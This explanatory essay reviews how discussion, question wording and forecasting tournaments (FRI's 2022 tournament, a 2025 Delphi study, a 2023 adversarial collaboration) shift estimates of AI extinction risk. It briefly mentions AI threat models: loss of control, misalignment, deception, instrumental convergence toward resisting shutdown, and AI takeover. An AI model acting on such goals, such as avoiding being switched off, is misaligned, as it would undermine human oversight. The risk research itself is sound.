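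Psychologists usually give two reasons for this polarisation. Members of a group that leans one way hear mostly arguments for that side, and people like to be seen as sharing the group's values. Ten AI safety researchers who start between 20% and 30% could easily end up agreeing on 40%, and ten sceptics could talk each other down from 1% to 0.1%. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, especially if the organiser did not mix people with different views.

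Whether the groups meet online or in person may matter less. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a randomised trial in Finland that compared in-person meetings with a human moderator, video calls with a human moderator, and an online platform with automated moderation. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three.

### Preparing people with a chatbot

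A study can also have people think alone before they talk to others. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested whether a chatbot could prepare people for a discussion. Their 1,173 American participants read a neutral introduction to one of three policies: live facial recognition by police, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or an end to federal funding for public broadcasting. Each participant then spent seven minutes on one of three tasks. Some watched an unrelated video. Others wrote down their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The rest covered the same ground with a chatbot instructed to ask questions and not take sides. Participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three, with others who had done the same task.

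The groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions, with quality scores 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. A difference of 0.31 means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Li and colleagues found the benefit in the 303 groups whose members had started on opposing sides, but found no clear difference in the 88 groups without such disagreement.

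Participants score higher when they justify their claims, respect counterarguments and look for common ground. The score does not measure accuracy, and the questions had no correct answers. The AI model that served as the chatbot also did the scoring, so it might have given higher scores to participants who had picked up its way of arguing. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model's and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found them consistent.

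Better discussion did not lead to larger changes of mind. Between the start and the end, people moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale in the chatbot condition, 0.76 in the writing condition and 0.79 in the video condition. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot mainly affected when people changed their answers: 30% of those who used it had done so before the discussion, compared with 23% of those in the writing condition. An organiser who asks for estimates only at the beginning and end would miss this difference, so it is worth asking in the middle too.

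Those who wrote alone also took slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video, by 0.14 standard deviations. The effect is small and comes from one of many exploratory comparisons, but it is consistent with the worry that people who reflect alone mostly collect reasons for what they already believe. One remedy is to ask people to explain step by step how something would happen. Li and colleagues cite Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2013), who found that such explanations made political views less extreme, while listing reasons did not.

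### Wording the question

A small change in a question's wording can move estimates more than weeks of argument. Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of AI researchers about extinction caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% among other researchers, who were asked about extinction caused by "future AI advances" in general. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all of them combined. Naming a specific cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Deliberation could have the same effect, since participants may spend hours on detailed stories about how AI escapes control.

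The answer format also affected the estimates. All the researchers divided 100% among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the worst outcome a mean of 9%, well below the mean of 16.2% on the direct question about extinction or disempowerment.

Answers about dates were even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task within a given number of years, and asked others how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Both versions measure the same beliefs, but the chance reached 50% in 34 years on the first version and in 17 on the second. When they asked about machines doing every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. The people who answered about occupations had first considered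 several specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may explain part of the gap. The same group's earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also found framing effects on all its prediction questions.

The largest effect of this kind comes from a test with the public that Ezra Karger, research director of FRI, describes in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median estimates were 2% for extinction caused by AI and 5% for extinction from any cause. The researchers then asked again, but first showed people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had them answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 30 million for AI and 1 in 15 million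 for all causes. The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, although people had been given no arguments about AI.

The second survey both changed the answer format and added the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. A follow-up suggests the examples mattered a lot. When the researchers removed the least likely ones, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have just wanted the lowest answer available, in which case 1 in 30 million is no more their real estimate than 2% was. At the time of the interview, FRI had not tried this with superforecasters or domain experts, who are more used to probabilities and might be less easily swayed.

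An organiser should use exactly the same wording, answer format and examples before and after the deliberation. Giving different versions to random subsets of participants also helps, provided that each person sees the same version both times. If estimates rise under every version, the wording is unlikely to be the cause. For low probabilities, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies and warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because some readers think that 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. An organiser could write 0.4% as "0.4%, or 4 in every 1,000" and compare it with "20 in every 1,000".

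Organisers can also check how well people handle small probabilities by including questions with known answers, such as the chance of dying from a bee sting. Karger proposes testing question formats this way. He says researchers do not yet know whether people answer such questions better immediately or after thinking hard, which is a serious gap in the case for deliberating about very small risks.

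### Finding a fair comparison

Suppose 100 people estimate AI risk before a month of discussion. Half say 2% and half say 20%, so the mean is 11%. Nobody changes their mind, but 30 of the people at 2% leave, which raises the mean to almost 15%. An organiser who compared only the two means would wrongly conclude that deliberation had made people more worried. Comparing each person's final answer with their own first answer avoids this mistake, because the 70 who stayed also averaged almost 15% at the start.

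Matching answers in this way does not show what the people who left would have said. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its researcher surveys, Grace handles missing answers by assuming the worst case. About 95% of people who began the 2023 survey finished it. Even if the missing 5% were the least worried of all, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5%. But if a deliberation loses a third of its participants, the true median could lie anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles of those who stayed. Online events may be especially prone to such losses, as Gelauff and colleagues note that signing up for them is easy and attendance is then less predictable.

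Even with complete answers, a study needs a control group of similar people who answer on the same dates but do not deliberate. This group shows how much answers change because of news or because people tend to answer the same question differently on different occasions. In Li and colleagues' trial, 17% of participants who watched an unrelated video for seven minutes changed their answer, compared with 30% of those who talked to the chatbot. The chatbot's effect was therefore closer to 13 percentage points.

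A control group is most important when the organiser has chosen people for their extreme views. Someone who answers 40% today may usually think 30%, and someone who answers 0.01% may usually think 0.1%. Their next answers will tend to be closer to their usual views, so the gap between worried and sceptical participants will shrink even without deliberation. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a control group of equally extreme people who don't deliberate would show how large the effect is.

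With enough volunteers, an organiser can separate the effects of events, further thought and other people's arguments. Suppose three random groups receive the same briefing and begin with a mean estimate of 10%. A month later, the mean is 12% among people given no task, 13% among those who spent ten hours thinking alone, and 17% among those who spent ten hours in discussion. Events and repeated questioning then account for about two points of the increase, solitary thought for one more, and other people's arguments for another four. This breakdown is approximate because the people given no task may still have thought about the question, and a discussion can change how its members read the news.

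People who talk to each other don't give independent answers. If one eloquent member shifts the estimates of a group of ten, that is closer to one observation than to ten. The usual correction divides the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between members' changes. With 100 people in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the study is about as informative as one with 36 independent people.

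Participants may also say what they think the organiser wants to hear. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth hinted to people what result the researchers expected. Across eleven standard tasks, they concluded that such pressure would typically shift answers by about 0.13 standard deviations. That is modest, but it is close to the effect of Li and colleagues' chatbot, which raised people's reported empathy for their opponents by only 0.15 standard deviations more than writing alone did. A group that campaigns about AI risk should therefore have somebody neutral collect the answers in private. AI Impacts also keeps its invitations vague, and in 2023 told researchers only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress".

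Finally, the organiser should ask everyone, including the control group, for their estimates again a few months later. Some changes last. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) found that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth, and that the effect was still there two months later. But if participants return to their first estimates, the organiser can't be sure whether a persuasive speaker's influence has worn off or they have forgotten a good argument. Asking them to restate the main arguments at the follow-up would help to distinguish the two.

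### Calculating the change

Organisers often report how much the group's median estimate changed. This can differ greatly from the median of participants' individual changes, which measures how much the typical participant moved.

| Participant | Before | After, if only Chen changes | After, if everyone but Chen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Ben | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Chen | 5% | 12% | 5% |
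| Dina | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Emil | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Group median | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Median change | | 0 points | +2 points |

The median more than doubles if only one of the five people, Chen, changes his mind, but it stays the same if the other four become more worried instead. Reporting both figures, along with how many people raised, lowered or kept their estimates, prevents either figure from misleading readers.

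The size of a change also depends on the scale. Suppose a worried group moves from 25% to 20% and a sceptical group from 0.10% to 0.12%, much as in an adversarial collaboration that FRI ran in 2023. The gap falls from 24.9 to 19.88 percentage points, a reduction of about 20%. In log odds, written ln(p/(1 − p)), the starting gap is

ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −1.10 + 6.91 = 5.81,

and the later gap is

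ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.0012/0.9988) ≈ −1.39 + 6.72 = 5.34.

That is a reduction of only about 8%. The worried group accounted for practically all the movement in percentage points, but the sceptics accounted for nearly 40% of it in log odds, because raising a very small estimate by a fifth takes substantial evidence. The change looks larger as a ratio, with the worried group's estimate falling from 250 times the sceptics' to 167 times, a drop of a third.

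Percentage points are the better scale for decisions such as the civil servant's, since her expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. Log odds are better for judging how strongly people responded to evidence. If two people agree that a new finding is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, each should double their odds. Someone at 25% should go to 40%, and someone at 0.10% to about 0.20%. The first estimate rises by 15 percentage points and the second by about 0.1, but both rise by the same amount in log odds. Log odds are infinite for anyone who answers exactly 0% or 100%, so organisers should report those answers separately.

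Measured in log-odds, the public's drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million under a different answer format was about 46 times as large as the worried group's drop from 25% to 20%. Comparing very small probabilities between studies that used different answer formats is therefore nearly useless.

### Checking for too much movement

These calculations don't show whether people were right to change their minds. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, presents a partial test that doesn't require knowing the outcome. A rational person who keeps making large changes to her estimate should, on average, become more certain.

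Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's estimate. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. By the martingale property, a rational person's next estimate q averages to her present estimate p, so the expected squared change is the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) minus the average of (q − q²), which is the same quantity because q averages to p. Expected movement therefore equals expected uncertainty reduction.

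The civil servant's deliberation passes the test because her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. She started at 10% and expected a 2/3 chance of ending at 2% and a 1/3 chance of ending at 26%. Her expected movement is 2/3 × 0.08² + 1/3 × 0.16² = 0.0128. Her uncertainty starts at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and is expected to end at 2/3 × 0.0196 + 1/3 × 0.1924 = 0.0772, which is also a fall of 0.0128.

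She might instead give five monthly estimates of 10%, 20%, 8%, 18% and 10%. The squared changes are then 0.0100, 0.0144, 0.0100 and 0.0064, so her total movement is 0.0408. Her uncertainty is 0.09 at the start and the end, so it has not fallen. She may be overreacting to each month's news, or her answers may just be noisy. If every estimate contained a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the errors would add about 0.0072 to her movement, much less than 0.0408.

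One person's series can't settle the matter, because the equality holds only on average. If the civil servant ends at 26%, her uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.1924 even though she did nothing wrong. Organisers should average over many people and preferably several questions, because participants who react to the same surprising event can all look irrational. A large excess of movement in the average then suggests overreaction or careless answers, while a shortfall suggests that people are responding too little to what they learn. Passing the test doesn't show that anyone is accurate, because a person can respond sensibly to new evidence after starting from a badly mistaken estimate.

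Squaring the changes also gives most of the weight to people with moderate estimates. A fall from 25% to 20% adds 0.0025 to the total, while a sceptic who doubles her estimate from 0.1% to 0.2% adds only 0.000001. In a study that mixes worried people with sceptics, the organiser should run the test on each group separately, because otherwise the sceptics' answers will barely affect the result.

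## A four-month tournament between superforecasters and domain experts

In June 2022, FRI brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month exercise in forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that helped others forecast well. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) describes a plan to combine domain experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction so that the two groups would converge on good answers. Their forecasts on AI were almost as far apart at the end as at the start.

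The Forecasting Research Institute counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its summary of the AI results. It may have swapped the two figures, because 88 superforecasters answered the question about extinction from AI and the tournament's full report lists 80 experts. Thirty-two of those experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

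### Stages and rewards

Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, argued in online comment threads and revised their answers. In the third stage, FRI merged teams so the two groups could argue with each other. Finally, each team summarised its arguments, read other teams' summaries and made its last revisions.

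For questions with an answer by 2030, FRI could reward accuracy directly with a scoring rule, which compares each forecast with what happened. A well-designed rule makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the penalty is the squared error, and a participant believes that an event has a 10% chance. If she states a probability r, her expected penalty is

0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × r²,

which is smallest when r is 10%.

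For questions about the distant future, FRI used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates and predicted what other superforecasters and other experts would say, and they scored higher the closer those predictions came. A participant could therefore put the risk of extinction at 10% and still score well by correctly predicting that most people would say much less. According to FRI, people who are good at this also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the same holds over decades. One superforecaster worried that the method encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from relying on evidence they could not easily explain, although he thought the incentives might have been too weak to do much harm.

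FRI also gave prizes for good written explanations. Participants exchanged millions of words, but only some were about AI, since the tournament had 59 questions and FRI asked each person to concentrate on at least 15.

### How little the estimates moved

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. The final medians for AI were as follows.

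| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Superforecasters, already more sceptical than the domain experts, became somewhat more so during the persuasion stages. The domain experts also lowered their estimates, by enough to narrow the gap slightly. Experts on long-run risk in general showed no clear pattern. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. The tournament had no control group, so even the small changes might have happened without discussion.

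The two groups also differed widely on the risk of human extinction from any cause. Rodriguez and Harris report that superforecasters put the chance by 2100 at 1%, while experts put it at 6%.

The two groups agreed much more about what to do. FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, and then the time of 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. When FRI asked them to allocate $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear weapons first and AI second. So someone choosing where to give the next grant might not have needed the groups to agree on a probability. The disagreement matters more for expensive measures, because whether they are worthwhile depends on the size of the risk and not just its rank.

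### Searching for confirmation

Karger and colleagues say the result would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians, people who revise their probabilities by the rules of probability theory as they learn. A Bayesian treats another careful person's estimate as evidence, so an expert at 3% who meets a group of superforecasters at 0.38% should lower their estimate, and the superforecasters should raise theirs, unless each side thinks it has nothing to learn from the other.

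The result is less puzzling if participants had limited time and attention and looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already believed. Karger and colleagues suggest that people do this more freely when the risk of embarrassment is remote. Forecasters who are badly wrong about 2100 will probably never have to admit it, whereas errors about next year soon come to light.

They offer two findings in support. Participants who were most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

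Both findings fit the explanation, but both also have innocent interpretations. Someone who thinks AI is harmless today but could be deadly in 2060 would give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. When the experts overestimated other people's worry, they may have been generalising from the people they knew. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

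FRI also found that participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. This adds little independent evidence that the less worried participants had better judgement, because the more worried ones scored badly by overestimating everyone else's worry. Superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring also came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

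The explanation would be more convincing with evidence about what participants read and ignored. An experimenter could offer people articles for and against their view, and check whether they favor the supporting articles more when the question is about 2100 than when it is about next year.

### Other reasons for the stalemate

Perhaps the participants never argued properly. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member insisted humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Other participants saw careless answers, such as a higher probability that an event would happen by 2030 than by 2050.

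The order of the stages made this worse. One participant wrote that by the time superforecasters and experts met, they had already been taking part for months, and FRI no longer required them to post in the forum. He also wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, which would fit the polarisation in the Colorado discussion groups. Another participant said he had never seen a comment thread lead both people to change their minds, and had wanted to set up calls instead.

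Limited engagement can't be the whole explanation, because *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. More hours of the same discussion might not have helped either. One superforecaster thought the persuasion stages, which lasted nearly three months, stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to drop most of the questions and argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

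Some participants did persuade others. One expert said he had convinced quite a few people to raise their estimates by pointing out considerations they had missed and clearing up misreadings of the questions. The biggest change anyone described was on a different subject, the cost of the largest AI training run. Domain experts cut their forecast from $10 billion to $180 million after the persuasion stages, which brought them close to the superforecasters. This fits Karger and colleagues' theory, since the experts changed their forecast on a question that would be resolved within a few years. However, few domain experts answered some of the optional questions, so a handful of people may account for the drop.

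Agreement did not make the forecasters more accurate either. Superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and domain experts expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than five months after the tournament ended, had probably already cost about $60 million. Discussion may have led the experts to abandon a more accurate forecast.

The two sides may also have started from different beliefs that argument could not easily change. People who agree on how strongly a new fact counts as evidence shift their estimates by the same amount in log odds, so the gap between them on that scale stays the same. Different starting points can therefore explain why the two sides did not converge, but they don't explain why the estimates moved so little.

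Enthusiasts had wrongly promised human-level machines for decades, and many superforecasters suspected that recent progress would fall short too. They also doubted that AI could kill nearly everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples who don't depend on the outside world, so an AI would have to hunt down people who were no threat to it. Teams on the other side argued that progress had been rapid for years, that AI might design or release a pathogen, and that armed forces might adopt systems they did not understand.

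A survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement was about AI's future abilities. Among those who answered it, superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% and domain experts at 2%, a gap of 2.2 in log odds. FRI then asked them to assume that cheap AI could replace human labour by 2070. The estimates rose to 1% and 6%, and the gap shrank by about a sixth, to 1.84. When they instead assumed that the world economy would grow at least 15% beyond its previous peak in some year by 2070, the estimates were 1% and 3%, and the gap was about half the original, at 1.12.

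These results suggest that between a sixth and a half of the gap came from disagreement about whether very powerful AI would arrive in time, and the rest from disagreement about what such AI would do. The calculation is crude because only 21 to 23 domain experts answered, and the later questions were about extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it.

Limited knowledge of AI may also have mattered. The superforecaster who complained about the number of questions met nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts. He changed one sceptic's mind about whether AI could ever understand causality by pointing him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He suspected the sceptic had similar doubts that never came up.

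If few participants knew much about AI, they probably relied on other people's numbers. FRI's background material listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated the best-known pessimistic estimate, 10%, as an upper limit. Another thought that about an eighth of his group had copied an argument by Carlsmith and filled in their own probabilities. People who borrow an estimate can't easily say what would change it, and may have few arguments to offer someone who disagrees.

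These explanations are compatible, and the tournament was not designed to separate them. The practical obstacles that participants described do weaken the case for motivated reasoning. Many people had too many questions, too little knowledge of AI and no good way to talk, so they would have struggled to agree however open-minded they were.

### Accuracy on questions that have been answered

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions it counts in the tournament. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate on those questions. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart in accuracy, which could be due to chance.

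Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

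| Question | Probability superforecasters gave to what happened | Probability domain experts gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, by a factor of between two and four. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so the results are not independent. If they were, multiplying the factors would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the evidence may be closer in strength to what a single question would provide.

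The overall scores were nevertheless equal, partly because experts in other fields had also expected too much change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and climate experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and climate experts 0.60 million. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly, which made the experts look better on AI and worse on climate.

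Neither group showed much foresight on these questions. Individual participants far outperformed educated members of the public, but they did not beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change or another that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their long-term estimates. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk by 2100 than the least accurate quarter. FRI had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust.

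The AI results should still change some estimates. A superforecaster who gave a low estimate because she thought powerful AI was unlikely this century has lost part of her reason for it. If she now assumes that AI will be able to replace human labour by 2070, the typical superforecaster's answer under that assumption suggests an estimate of about 1%. But how accurately someone predicted AI's progress in mathematics or on other benchmarks doesn't establish whether they are right about AI killing everyone.

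Sceptics' mistakes about AI will also tend to show up sooner than those of people who worry too much. A sceptic's forecast that AI won't reach some level by 2025 can be refuted in 2025, but nobody can refute a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 before the century is over. Some further evidence will come in 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

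### A Delphi study of 272 experts

A Delphi exercise has no teams or comment threads to keep up with, so it avoids some of the problems the tournament's participants complained about. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran one with 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

In September 2025 the experts rated whichever of 24 risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons people had given, without names, and could revise their own answers. They repeated this in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Some used their comments to reply to their peers, including one who objected that others were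 underrating how often users deliberately provoke chatbots into producing toxic content.

The experts' final estimates averaged a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, if companies and governments took no additional precautions. For 18 of the 24 risks, the chance was at least 10%. These figures can't be compared directly with the tournament's, because Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, while the tournament's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or some 800 million people. Their experts also had no incentive for accuracy, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

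Saeri and colleagues report the experts' final estimates but don't compare them between rounds, so their results don't show whether anyone's estimates changed, or in which direction. They have published their data, so someone else may be able to check. To save time, the researchers filled in each person's previous answers in later rounds. This made it easier to leave an estimate alone than to reconsider it, which any check should take into account.

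Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most experts chose the median itself. At the end, 81% of ratings met that standard where the median expert judged a group "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, compared with 14% where the median was "moderately vulnerable". Without figures for the first round, it isn't clear how much of this agreement the feedback produced.

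The experts still disagreed about catastrophe after all three rounds. Most thought substantial harm was likely, but they differed sharply over how probable the worst outcomes were. They disagreed more about misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities than about risks such as cybercrime, for which there are past cases to count. In comments on misalignment, some experts considered the danger implausible with current designs, while others considered it unlikely but possibly "rapidly catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements without resolving them, and suggest that adversarial collaboration would work better. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried that in 2023, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI.

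## Eight weeks of discussion between the worried and the sceptical

The 22 participants spent April and May 2023 trying to work out why they disagreed. Half were sceptics, who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. FRI expected the other half, the "concerned" group, to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

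FRI chose sceptics who had explained their forecasts well in the tournament and got on with other participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

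Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would substantially change someone's estimate. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. Between calls, participants argued in an online forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange turned combative. The sceptics were also asked to read essays by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

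FRI defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Permanent disempowerment alone would not count.

### Small changes with several causes

| Estimate of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
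| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose but their mean fell, so the discussion did not clearly make them more worried. Five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one changed a number only to correct a typing error.

The concerned group changed their estimates more consistently. Six people lowered theirs and nobody raised theirs. If rises and falls were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. But the six had also lived through the same two months of news, when GPT-4 had just come out and governments and the public were starting to react.

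Three of the six credited that reaction. One lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more achievable. Another, who went from 21% to 18%, described thinking harder about regulation, which had barely featured in their original reasoning. This change seems to reflect both new events and further thought, and even the participant might not know how much each contributed.

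Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and one gave no reason. The third had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive, so their estimate fell, though they may have been just as worried as before.

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by much less in log odds. The civil servant's precaution was worth buying if the risk was above 6%. The typical sceptic would still have advised her against it, and the typical concerned participant would still have advised her to buy it.

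### Whether the two sides understood each other

FRI considered four explanations for the remaining gap: the two sides had not engaged properly, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different worldviews.

Critics of the 2022 tournament had favoured the first explanation. FRI tested it by asking participants at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group's account of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both groups listed the arguments that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical.

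The sceptics could also explain why others were worried. They mentioned the speed of recent progress, commercial pressure to cut corners, and the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend (alignment). They also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against poor engagement, which seems fair. The researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. People can also recite an argument without having thought through what would follow if it were true. A stricter test would be to mix anonymous summaries by supporters and opponents of a view and check whether other supporters could tell them apart.

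The sceptics also spent more than twice as long on the project as the worried group, and had reading and seminars devoted to the other side's case. The study is therefore a better test of whether long exposure to the worried group's arguments changes sceptics' minds than of the reverse. FRI assigned the reading as preparation, so some sceptics may have done it before giving their first estimates. If so, the results would not include its effect on them.

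### How to score a crux

If the groups disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030, finding out what happens should bring their estimates closer together. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the most promising into 37 forecasting questions, 33 meant to take ten minutes each and four about an hour each. Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then calculated what their estimate of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

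FRI scored each crux by its "value of information", meaning how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate. In Good's theorem, by contrast, information is valuable because it improves a decision.

Its main example is a person at 25% who finds a crux with a 20% chance of lowering her estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance of raising it to 29.7%. These average to her present estimate, as the martingale property requires:

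0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The score corresponds to the expected fall in her uncertainty, measured as

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is zero when she is certain and largest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, it is 0.244 at 25%, 0.101 at 6.2% and 0.264 at 29.7%. After she learns the answer, her expected uncertainty is

0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8 × 0.264 ≈ 0.231.

The crux therefore removes about 0.013 of her 0.244, or 5%. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. The most informative question was worth 5.3% of what the oracle would provide for the median concerned participant, and 9.5% for the median sceptic.

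A score of 5% may make the crux seem less important than it is. She expects her estimate to move by an average of 7.5 percentage points, a fifth of the 37.5 points she would expect from the oracle. The score is lower than a fifth because the logarithmic measure gives less weight to small changes, and four times out of five her estimate would rise by less than five points.

The score depends partly on how likely an event is, so alarming but improbable events get low scores. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but thought this had well under a 1% chance of happening. Someone deciding what to watch for should keep a separate list of such events, which FRI calls red flags.

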